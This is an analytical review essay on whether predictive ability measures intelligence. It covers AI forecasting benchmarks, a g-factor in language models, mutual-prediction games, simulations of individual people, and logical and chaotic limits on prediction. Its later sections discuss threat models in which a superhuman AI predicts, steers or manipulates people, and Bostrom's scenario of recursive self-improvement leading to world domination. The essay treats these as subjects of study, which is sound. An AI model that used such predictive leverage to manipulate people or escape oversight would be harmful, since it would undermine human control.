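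Metaculus's own bots give the most controlled comparison of models because their prompts are nearly identical. The table shows some of the 65 bots that Metaculus ranked against each other in spring 2026. "High" means the developer set the model to reason longer before answering.

| Model | Average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
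| GPT-5.2, high | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 3.7 to 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 2.9 to 9.5 |

More reasoning seems to improve forecasts, as expected if forecasting draws on general ability. But GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-5.1, and the older o3 came close to both. The score ranges overlap so much that these tests are far better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones.

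### Whether one score can stand for the rest

For more than a century, psychologists have known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise this with a general factor, *g*, the weighted average of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of that variation. If AI models had a strong general factor and forecasting scores correlated strongly with it, a forecasting test could stand in for many other tests.

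Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor in 19 language models, using five tests of exam knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac, whom Krakauer cites, had earlier found 66% in a study of 591 models.

Part of this pattern, like the correlations between compression and test scores, arises because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Vocabulary and arithmetic scores would similarly correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15, because older children tend to be better at both. Krakauer makes this point about models, and adds that they learn from overlapping text and that developers deliberately improve them on well-known tests.

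The factor also seems to have weakened. On a set of four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. Models that search deeply for an answer improved more in mathematics than on tests of broad knowledge. This evidence is only suggestive, because the later group contained just four models. But the correlation between scores on a programming test and a test of difficult exam knowledge was only 0.04, which is a reason to doubt that all of a model's abilities can be inferred from one score.

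None of the five tests behind the 90% figure involves forecasting, so Krakauer's result can't show that forecasting shares the factor. Karger and colleagues, who introduced ForecastBench, reported in 2025 that models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, tended to forecast more accurately. The first claim depends on correlations of this kind, but this one is open to the same objection about newer models being better at everything, and the models it covers are now old.

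This evidence supports treating predictive accuracy as one of several indicators of general ability. The correlation is positive but small among people, and probably larger among AI models, at least across generations. But a model's score also depends on its scaffolding, its data and the market prices it has seen. A measure of intelligence would have to change when, and only when, intelligence does, but an hour of training or a newspaper subscription can change a forecasting score.

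Most of the tests also leave out conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else does, even though answering them matters a great deal for making good decisions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones about whether something will happen. A year later, experts still thought the systems were worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. A general deciding whether to attack needs to know what her enemy will do if she advances and what he will do if she waits, and she could get both wrong despite an excellent record of forecasting which wars break out.

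## Comparing agents by who can predict whom

No forecasting tournament tests the ability the general needs, which is to predict one particular enemy. *More on predicting agents* suggests comparing two agents directly instead of giving each an overall score. On this relative measure, P is more intelligent than A if P can predict A and A can't predict P.

According to *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026), Alan Turing made a related argument in 1948. He said that whether people see intelligence in a machine depends partly on the people themselves, and that those who can explain and predict what it does are little inclined to call it intelligent. A chess program might therefore seem intelligent to a beginner but mechanical to the programmer who wrote it.

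### A game with polynomials

In the LessWrong post's game, A chooses its moves using a polynomial, and P tries to predict them by fitting polynomials to A's past moves. Suppose A uses x², so it plays 0, 1 and 4 at x = 0, 1 and 2. If P can represent only straight lines, its least-squares fit is 2x − 1/3. This line misses the three moves by 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3 and predicts 5.67 at x = 3, where A plays 9. Watching for longer doesn't help. If P refits the line to all four moves, it gets 3x − 1 and predicts 11 at x = 4, where A plays 16.

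If P can represent quadratics, three noiseless observations are enough, because only one curve of degree two or less passes through three given points. P then predicts every later move exactly. The post says that P succeeds if its polynomials have a higher degree than A's, and that it will mostly make some errors if they have a lower one. It leaves out the case of equal degree, which is also sufficient. Two agents that both act by quadratics and can both represent them would predict each other perfectly, so foreseeing a rival doesn't require any superiority over it. (Agents that react to each other's predictions are harder to foresee.)

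Extra capacity can even be a handicap when observations are scarce. If P also considers cubics, it can't settle on x² after three moves, because x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) fits them just as well but predicts 15 rather than 9 at x = 3. P needs a fourth observation or a preference for simpler rules.

Noise makes this worse. If P misreads A's third move as 5 instead of 4, the quadratic's next prediction jumps from 9 to 12. When random errors in the observations have a standard deviation above about 0.8, the straight line has a smaller average squared error at x = 3 than the quadratic, even though A never follows a straight line.

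P also needs to consider the right kind of rule. Suppose A doubles its move each time, playing 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A quadratic through the first three moves predicts 7 for the fourth, and a cubic through the first four predicts 15 for the fifth. Whatever degree P uses, its first prediction is 1 too low. No polynomial can match doubling forever, even though doubling is hardly more sophisticated than squaring.

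Finally, P has to finish its calculation before A moves. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard studies a game in which a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1 in every round. The predictor wins if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. He proves that for any limit on computing time, some predictor eventually wins every round against any evader that stays within the limit. After n rounds, this predictor runs every evader program up to n bits long and discards those that contradict the evader's moves so far. It then plays the next move of the first program left.

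After 100 rounds the predictor would have about 10³⁰ programs to run, so nobody could build it. The proof also works for an evader, which can use the same method and play the opposite of the move it expects. Whichever side has enough extra computing power wins, so Hibbard describes the game as an arms race.

He also ran a more realistic version, in which each player learned from a small lookup table that grew when the player won and shrank when the player lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually gained all the table space and kept it, unless the players chose randomly often enough.

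Hibbard's results are good evidence that an agent with much more computing power can predict a rival that can't predict it. They are weaker evidence about intelligence, because his ideal predictor wins by trying every program in turn, which seems only slightly cleverer than Block's machine, which looks up its replies.

### Random numbers and other objections

Readers of the post pointed out that an agent could make itself harder to outrank just by acting more randomly. In the extreme case, nobody can predict a true random number generator's next number, so this measure would rank nothing above it, even though it obviously isn't intelligent.

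The generator can't predict anything, so it doesn't outrank anybody either, but it still ties with the best forecaster in the world. Turing's version avoids this problem because he thought people also see no intelligence in behaviour with "little underlying plan".

The post's suggestion to grade predictions by KL divergence provides the basis for a better reply. KL divergence is the average extra log penalty a forecaster incurs for using her own probabilities instead of the true ones. If the generator produces 0 and 1 equally often, a forecaster who always says 50% has a KL divergence of zero, the best possible score. By this standard, the generator is among the easiest things to predict, and the forecaster ranks above it.

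This reply weakens the argument about losing control, because someone who knows only that her rival's moves are 50–50 has predicted him perfectly but has learned nothing that helps her guess his next move. The reply also fails for pseudorandom numbers, which a short program calculates from a secret starting value. The program's next number is certain, so a forecaster who says 50% falls a full bit short of a perfect prediction each time. Unless she has enough computing power to work out the starting value, she again ranks only equal to a few lines of code.

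Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, separate two skills that the relative measure combines. In their game, Alice wins a penny if both players show the same side of a coin, and Bob wins if they show different sides. Either player can avoid losing in the long run by choosing at random, which is easy. But noticing that the other player's choices aren't random, and using that to win, can be arbitrarily hard. It makes sense to count spotting patterns as a sign of intelligence, but not choosing at random.

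The post also predicts that an agent will change its goals as its understanding grows, partly because this would make it less predictable to adversaries. One reader replied that this would usually be self-defeating, since an agent with new goals stops pursuing its old ones. Better beliefs can change an agent's behaviour a great deal even if its goals stay the same.

Another objection is that learning arithmetic makes a person easier to outrank on the relative measure. An adult asked for 2 + 2 will say 4, while a small child might say "green". One commenter replied that schooling makes people predictable only within narrow areas. That is true, but the problem arises wherever a question has one right answer, because anyone who knows the answer can predict a competent person's response.

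Mutual prediction doesn't guarantee equal ability, either. In one reader's example, Alice favours teamwork and Bob favours independence. Each knows exactly what the other will do and thinks their own approach is better, but only one is right. Others replied that a single result could be luck, so we should test both strategies many times in different circumstances. This would help, but it would measure how well the strategies work rather than who can predict whom.

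The measure may not produce a ranking. Suppose Anna secretly reads Boris's letters, Boris reads Clara's, and Clara reads Anna's. Each can predict one of the others without being predictable to that person. By this measure, Anna is more intelligent than Boris, Boris is more intelligent than Clara, and Clara is more intelligent than Anna.

To avoid this, the measure would have to give both agents the same observations of each other and the same computing time. It would grade their probabilities with a proper scoring rule, relative to the best possible score against that rival, and give no credit for being hard to predict. It would also have to average over many rivals, since an agent might be good at predicting only one. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) describes similar tests, in which one agent has to predict a sequence that another produces.

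The measure would also have to count results to handle the case of Alice and Bob. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) does this by adapting Legg and Hutter's measure to games that always end and have bounded scores. For games with several players, it proposes a relative measure that could rank all the participants on a ladder. An agent could climb this ladder by making few mistakes, without predicting anybody especially well, so a measure changed in this way would mostly no longer be about prediction.

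### How many steps ahead people think

Economists have used a guessing game to study how well people predict each other, as in Nagel's experiment in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

The level-k model describes players by how many steps they reason. Level-0 players guess at random and average 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is level-0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is level-1 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. As the level rises, the guesses approach 0, the only number everyone could pick without anyone wanting to change.

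In practice almost nobody picks 0. According to *The p-beauty contest*, guesses cluster around 33 and 22, and researchers have replicated this pattern hundreds of times. So people typically think one or two steps ahead. The cognitive hierarchy model more realistically assumes that players expect the others to be a mixture of lower levels. For example, someone who thinks half the others are level-0 and half are level-1 expects an average of about 42 and guesses 28.

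A level-2 player can predict a level-1 player but not vice versa, and the relative measure is meant to capture this asymmetry. But reasoning further doesn't always improve prediction. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, if the average is 33, the winning number is 22. A mathematician who reasons perfectly about the game but misjudges the other players picks 0 and misses by 22, while someone who stops after one step and picks 33 misses by only 11.

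For the same reason, a guess of 22 doesn't necessarily show limited ability. The player may be unable to reason further, or may expect the others not to. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, try to separate these explanations by comparing large groups with pairs. When only two people play, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the safe choice whatever the opponent picks. A player who picks a higher number can't justify it by doubting the opponent's intelligence.

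Depth of reasoning may not be a stable trait, either. Georganas and colleagues had the same people play two kinds of game, and the number of steps of reasoning a person seemed to use in one didn't predict the number in the other. If that holds generally, which of two people can out-think the other depends on the game.

### How well AI predicts groups

AI systems can now make predictions about real people on a large scale, but their accuracy is easy to misread. If 90% of customers tip, a program that predicts everyone will tip is right 90% of the time without using any information about individual customers. That might be good enough for a restaurant chain, but it is less useful to someone who needs to predict what one rival will do.

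Predictions about groups are fairly good. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop. On opinion surveys, it correctly predicts the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. About 6 in every 100 of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution.

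In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) predicted individual choices in psychology experiments with a model called Centaur. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments, then tested it on participants whose data they had held back. Centaur typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 64% (converted from average log scores), compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

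Centaur's input includes the choices a person has already made in an experiment, but no other information about her. Binz and colleagues say they want to add data on age, personality and social position so that a future model could capture individual differences.

One of their tests suggests that skill at predicting one kind of opponent may not carry over to another. In economic games, Centaur predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. Binz and colleagues count this as a success because Centaur was meant to imitate people, and people showed the same pattern.

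Critics have mostly attacked the idea that Centaur explains the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is a model of behaviour without cognition, and that it would probably fit almost any data with some statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions what its success shows. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a rival who wants to know someone's next move needs only an accurate prediction.

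### How well AI predicts one person

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate particular people. An AI system interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The first version of the work reported 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later, not that 85% of the simulations' answers were right.

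The revised version uses a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, and includes a baseline. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would be right 59.3% of the time, while participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. A program with no information about any individual would score 75% on the scale that produced the well-known 85% figure.

Two other studies tested simulations on new questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions to create a "digital twin" of that person. They then ran 19 new studies on the twins and the people, covering subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) interviewed 46 people and had GPT-5 predict how each would resolve 25 moral and personal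 dilemmas.

The table compares predictions that used information about the person with guesses made without it. For Peng and colleagues, the same model makes the guess without any personal information. The other guesses are the most common answer or the average choice.

| What the model predicted | With information about the person | Ignoring the person | The person's own repeat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
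| Survey answers, Park and colleagues | 72.8% | 59.3% | 79.5% |
| Economic games, average error (lower is better), Park and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Answers in 19 new studies, accuracy from 0 to 1, Peng and colleagues | 0.748 | 0.734 | – |
| Choices in 25 dilemmas, Su and colleagues | 40.0% | 40.7% | – |

On the survey, interviews and questionnaires together closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the person's own consistency. But they didn't help at all with the economic games, in which people played for real money and their earnings could depend on one another's choices. Park and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to expect more rational, money-maximising play than people show. The games are the test most like a contest between rivals, so this failure matters more here than the success with surveys.

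Twins with full personal records were no more accurate than versions given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues report that human experts also generally failed to predict how the twins would behave.

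The dilemma study is small, but its margins of error rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Su and colleagues also had another AI model look for the cause of GPT-5's mistakes. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The same interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types, but not their decisions.

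Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* why such predictions can look better than they are. They split each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. If people rate a policy 70 out of 100 on average and Maria rates it 85, her deviation is 15. Across four datasets, language models accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in these deviations. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the models' predictions.

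The missing part is mostly stable, since 61% of the variation in people's deviations persisted when they answered the same questions about four weeks later. Most of this stable variation came from views on particular questions, such as liking jazz but disliking coriander, rather than from a general tendency to give high or low answers. The model recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. The model did much better on support for government policies than on other questions. This may be why simulations do well on social surveys, since someone's view on one political issue often reveals their view on another.

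More text about a person doesn't necessarily help, either. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts didn't consistently improve the answers, and the models did worse with people who had extreme traits. The study used old models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better. But if they still do worse with extreme traits, that could matter in real contests, because people who lead armies or found companies are probably less typical than most.

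These studies give reason to doubt that the more intelligent of two agents will predict the other better. A dull rival who has watched Maria make the same choice before may well predict her better than a brilliant one who has only read her personality profile. A defender of the argument can reply that a brilliant rival would also look for records of her past choices, and would have plenty to discover in the stable differences that current models miss.

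## Limits on predicting rivals, people and chaotic systems

Even a brilliant rival with a complete record of Maria's past choices couldn't foresee everything she will do. Some obstacles are logical, so extra intelligence can't remove them, while others come from physics or missing data. Several of the best-known obstacles limit human predictors but wouldn't stop a superhuman one, so they don't protect people from it.

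### An agent who does the opposite

Suppose Maria has decided to falsify any prediction she hears about herself. If someone tells her which way she will turn at the next junction, she turns the other way. No prediction she hears about her turn can be correct, even if the predictor knows everything about her and she is completely deterministic.

The philosopher Michael Scriven extended this to unannounced predictions in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). Someone with the same information and calculating ability as the predictor can work out the prediction and do something else. Scriven concluded that some human choices would be unpredictable even in a deterministic world.

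In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in Scriven's argument, which assumes that the predictor and Maria can both have enough time to finish their reasoning. The predictor has to work through Maria's reasoning, which includes her attempt to work out his prediction, so the longer she thinks, the longer he needs. She likewise needs longer the longer he thinks. Suppose each needs ten minutes more than the other takes. Either of them could have enough time, but they can't both have enough.

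This reply seems right, and it makes the outcome depend on who has more computing power, as in Hibbard's game between a predictor and an evader. Maria can escape a predictor if she can reproduce its reasoning, but she couldn't do that with a much faster machine.

*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) presents the contrary agent as a program that runs a prediction algorithm on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts, much like the sequences in Legg's proof that every computable predictor fails somewhere. The paper concludes that, in general, no algorithm can predict how an agent will behave. The construction shows only that no single algorithm is right about every agent, since a different algorithm could still predict this one.

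A predictor can also avoid the problem by keeping the prediction secret until the other person has acted. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that Alice can seal her prediction in an envelope that Bob opens only afterwards. She can even give him an encrypted copy in advance and hold back the key, which lets her prove later that she didn't change the prediction.

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010), Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers explain which part of Scriven's argument still holds. An observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict everything that happens in it, but a predictor inside may not be able to, because its predictions can affect the events it is trying to predict.

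An announced prediction can still be right if people react less stubbornly than Maria. Suppose the number of drivers who use a bridge is 900 minus half the number in the morning's traffic forecast. A forecast of 800 would be wrong, because only 500 drivers would come, but a forecast of 600 would be right.

Maria's policy would also be a poor defence against anyone who wanted to control her. A rival who knows that she contradicts every prediction can send her right by telling her that she will go left. At that junction, no prediction announced to her could be correct, but her rival would have complete control over her, in Dennett's sense that he could bring her into whichever state he wanted.

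### Two predictors who try to foresee each other

The strongest logical limit applies when both sides are predictors. David Wolpert proved this limit in *Physical limits of inference*, using definitions broad enough to cover people, computers and measuring instruments.

Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. A device is a pair of functions, X and Y, defined on U. In each history, X gives the device's setup, which includes the question it must answer, and Y gives its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that in every history with X = x, the device answers yes exactly when Γ = γ. So for each possible value, the device has a setup in which it correctly answers whether Γ has that value.

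Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proved that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's answers.

To prove this, suppose Alice and Bob are distinguishable devices that can infer each other's answers. Then Alice must have a setup for the question "Will Bob say yes?" in which her answer always matches his. Bob must have a setup for "Will Alice say no?" in which his answer is always the opposite of hers. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history. In that history, their answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

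The proof makes no assumptions about the laws of physics or the available computing power, so it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) calls the result the second "Laplace's demon" theorem. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and so could foresee the whole future. Wolpert's first demon theorem is that for any device, there is something it can't infer. For instance, no device can correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?", even if someone loaded the right answer into it beforehand.

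Neither theorem rules out one-sided prediction. Alice may be able to infer all of Bob's answers as long as he can't infer hers. Wolpert shows that in any group of distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others. This fits the idea of a single superior predictor, but it doesn't imply that any device will predict all the others, or that the one that does will be the most intelligent.

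Wolpert also proves that three devices can each infer the next in a circle, as Anna, Boris and Clara do, if any two of them can have any combination of setups. The circle is impossible if all three can have any combination at once.

The theorem also concerns guaranteed answers, and fallible predictors can do fairly well against each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin to decide whether to answer "Will the other say yes?" or "Will the other say no?" When they get the same question, they can both be right. When they get different questions, exactly one of them is right, so each can be right 75% of the time. Most questions about a rival are also less circular than these, since a general usually wants to know where the enemy will attack, not what the enemy will predict about her.

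### Rational players who can't learn to predict each other

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some simple games, players can't learn from experience to predict each other, even approximately.

The main example is a version of matching pennies in which the loser buys the winner a treat that depends on which sides the players show. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. They play every day, and neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

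Suppose A notices that B has been alternating and expects her to play tails next, so A will certainly play tails. If B also predicts well, she will foresee this and play heads, and A's prediction will be wrong. Whenever both players choose a definite move and both predict well, the one who is about to lose would rather switch. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them is choosing at random.

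But a strictly rational player chooses at random only if her two moves are exactly equally good. Say the history of play leads B to expect heads from A with a probability of 12.7%. Writing u for how much she values each result, she is indifferent only if

0.127 × u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy milkshake).

B could hold only a limited number of predictions at this point, because she has to base them on what she has seen so far, but her tastes could be any real numbers within some range. The chance that her tastes satisfy the equation exactly is therefore zero, so she won't randomise, and one of the players must be predicting badly.

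This version of the argument assumes that players think only about the current game. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, whatever their initial beliefs and however they learn. By their definition, a player learns to predict if the average squared gap between her forecast probabilities and her opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero. In the games they describe, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict. The bad predictions occur "a positive fraction of the time" according to the published abstract, but in almost every period according to Foster and Young's own copy of the paper.

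The result depends on a very strict idea of rationality, which excludes a player who would toss a coin when two moves are almost equally good. It also depends on what players believe at the start. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is using. This condition is much harder to meet than it looks, because each player's best strategy depends on her beliefs about the other's, and so may not be among the strategies the other considered possible.

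*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) presents a very large class of strategies that meets this condition. The players consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. When these players repeatedly play a known game, they learn to predict each other's probabilities and end up close to an equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by changing strategy. Foster and Young's proof doesn't apply to them because the oracle can make two moves exactly equally good, and because nobody can shift the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers.

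However, all the players have to use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. It seems much less reasonable for enemies, who have good reason to think in ways the other side doesn't expect.

Real games may be even harder. According to *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (2023), learning in complex games can take an extremely long time to settle down, or may never settle, because each player's learning changes the environment the others are trying to learn about.

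These limits do not protect an ordinary person from a superhuman predictor. Foster and Young assume that both players are perfectly rational and know only each other's past behavior. A machine that had read B's diary might know exactly how much she likes milkshakes and could use that to predict her next move, while she still could not predict the machine's. Even without the diary, an outsider might predict how often the players make each move in the long run, because under some simple learning rules these averages approach the equilibrium frequencies even though neither player can predict the other's next move.

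### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A predictor that doesn't reveal its predictions and has far more computing power than its rival would escape most of these logical limits, but it would still have to measure the world. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present state grow exponentially. If errors double every day, a forecaster who starts with an error of e and can tolerate an error of E has a prediction horizon of log₂(E/e) days, after which the forecast is useless. Measuring ten times more precisely extends the horizon by only about 3.3 days, and a million times more precisely by about 20.

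In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson use chaos to argue that machines can't greatly outperform people at some tasks. A machine can't be much better than people at noughts and crosses because people already play it almost perfectly. They argue that a machine also can't be much better at long-range prediction of chaotic systems, because nobody can do it well. For example, weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages when predicting more than about ten days ahead.

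Heninger also uses pinball as an example, and a rough calculation shows how a small error grows. Suppose the centres of the ball and a round bumper are 3 cm apart when they touch, and the ball then travels 6 cm to the next bumper. Because the bumper is curved, a ball that hits slightly to one side of where we expected bounces off at a different angle. For a nearly head-on hit, a sideways error of δ cm turns the ball's new path by about 2δ/3 radians. Over 6 cm, this adds 4δ cm to the original error, making it five times as large.

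An initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, so the ball might miss a bumper we predicted it would hit. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would let us predict only about four more bounces, and quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can measure both the ball's position and its speed.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos might also protect people from manipulation. They report that individual neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, although neurons can also behave regularly. If this makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, it would be harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over the long term. But they say it is still partly an open question whether tiny uncertainties in the brain grow large enough to change what someone does.

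Several readers replied that a system can be hard to predict and easy to steer. If errors double every day, so does the effect of a push, which after 20 days is about a million times its original size. Choosing the right push, though, requires knowing where the system would otherwise have gone. Someone who pushes without knowing this will change the state on day 20, but probably not to the one she wanted.

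Steering by repeated correction is much easier. Someone who measures the system every morning and corrects the error built up since the day before needs only a one-day forecast. One commenter makes the same point about pinball, where an expert keeps the ball in parts of the table where she can still control it instead of calculating the next 12 bounces. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how small, repeated adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern.

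But the steerer has to stay in contact with the system. Another commenter suggests that if a machine needed constant corrections to control someone, a nature retreat might be enough to free that person from its influence. The same commenter adds that other agents can cancel a steerer's small pushes if they can observe and react faster. These are sensible qualifications, but chaos still does little to protect people who can't get away or fight back.

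Chaos limits every predictor, however intelligent, but a rival can still gain an advantage by predicting further ahead than its opponent. If errors double daily, a rival whose measurements are 1,000 times more precise can predict about ten days further ahead. A general with a 15-day weather forecast has a useful advantage over one with a 5-day forecast, even though neither can forecast next month's weather.

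### How people's lives turn out

It is hard to say whether people's lives are chaotic in this sense, because nobody has equations for them. But researchers can test how well the best available methods predict those lives from good data.

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams data from a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child. The data included almost 13,000 variables collected by the time the child was nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

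Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions on families the teams hadn't seen, using a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, a typical error is about 11% smaller than if you always predicted the average, and at 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller. A simple statistical model with only four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

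These results are several years old, and the teams didn't have today's AI models. The results are also better evidence about the data than about the limits of prediction. About 4,000 families is a small sample for learning how 13,000 variables interact, and the surveys couldn't cover everything that matters. In a follow-up study, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and distinguished two kinds of error. Some error would remain even with a perfect model of the same data, for example because something important happened after the last survey. The rest arises because a model has too few cases to learn from.

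Richer data seems to help with some outcomes. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a transformer called life2vec on detailed Danish national registers of people's jobs, incomes and medical diagnoses. One task was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. According to press accounts, the model was right about 78% of the time in a group of whom half had died, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

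That is a real improvement on guessing, but death is unusually easy to predict because diagnoses give so much warning of it. A rival's decisions may come with much less warning. Like the studies of AI models that imitate individual people, this research suggests that a predictor's advantage over a person depends heavily on the records it can obtain. Given only the Fragile Families surveys, a superhuman predictor might do little better than the 160 teams, but it might have other records to use.

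### Whether limits on prediction prevent an intelligence explosion

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI might repeatedly improve its own intelligence until it was powerful enough to dominate the world. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), Sebastian Benthall replies that this requires the AI to keep improving its predictions, which it can't easily do by modifying itself. Benthall is apparently the forum user sbenthall, whose earlier posts supplied the middle steps of the joined argument.

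In Bostrom's model, intelligence I grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R, where O is the effort put into improving it and R, recalcitrance, is how hard further improvement is. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential when recalcitrance stays constant, but only linear when recalcitrance rises in proportion too. For example, suppose intelligence starts at 1 and O always equals I. After ten units of time, intelligence reaches about 22,000 if R stays at 1, but only 11 if R also equals I.

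To find out which case is more realistic, Benthall models a predictor that uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs from data. The predictor can improve in four ways.

- It can calculate the update more accurately, but no calculation can be better than exact.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior, meaning the beliefs it holds before seeing any data. Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to choose one, because any good reason for changing its beliefs would have to come from data.
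- It can get better data, which has no obvious limit, but for that it has to interact with the world.

He concludes that self-modification alone won't produce an intelligence explosion, and that people who worry about AI should focus on who can collect and store data. He admits that the argument isn't decisive.

The limits Benthall identifies are real, but he doesn't show that any system is near them. Exact Bayesian updating is far too slow for most realistic problems, so systems may still be able to improve a great deal by using better approximations. An AI could also buy faster hardware or collect more data, and Benthall agrees that both would improve its predictions. His argument works best against an AI with fixed hardware and data, and is much weaker against one with money and an internet connection.

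Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, replies more generally to such arguments. He accepts that noise builds up over time and that predicting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. But he argues that these limits don't show that humans are close to them, or that a machine would take long to go from below human level to above it. He concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and that we can't rule out AI becoming powerful fairly quickly.

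Superforecasters can see several times further ahead than regular forecasters, so regular forecasters must be well short of the limit on prediction, and there is no obvious reason to think superforecasters have reached it. One reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagines an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually smart people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal. It still couldn't predict the weather next year, but it would be far more capable than humanity.

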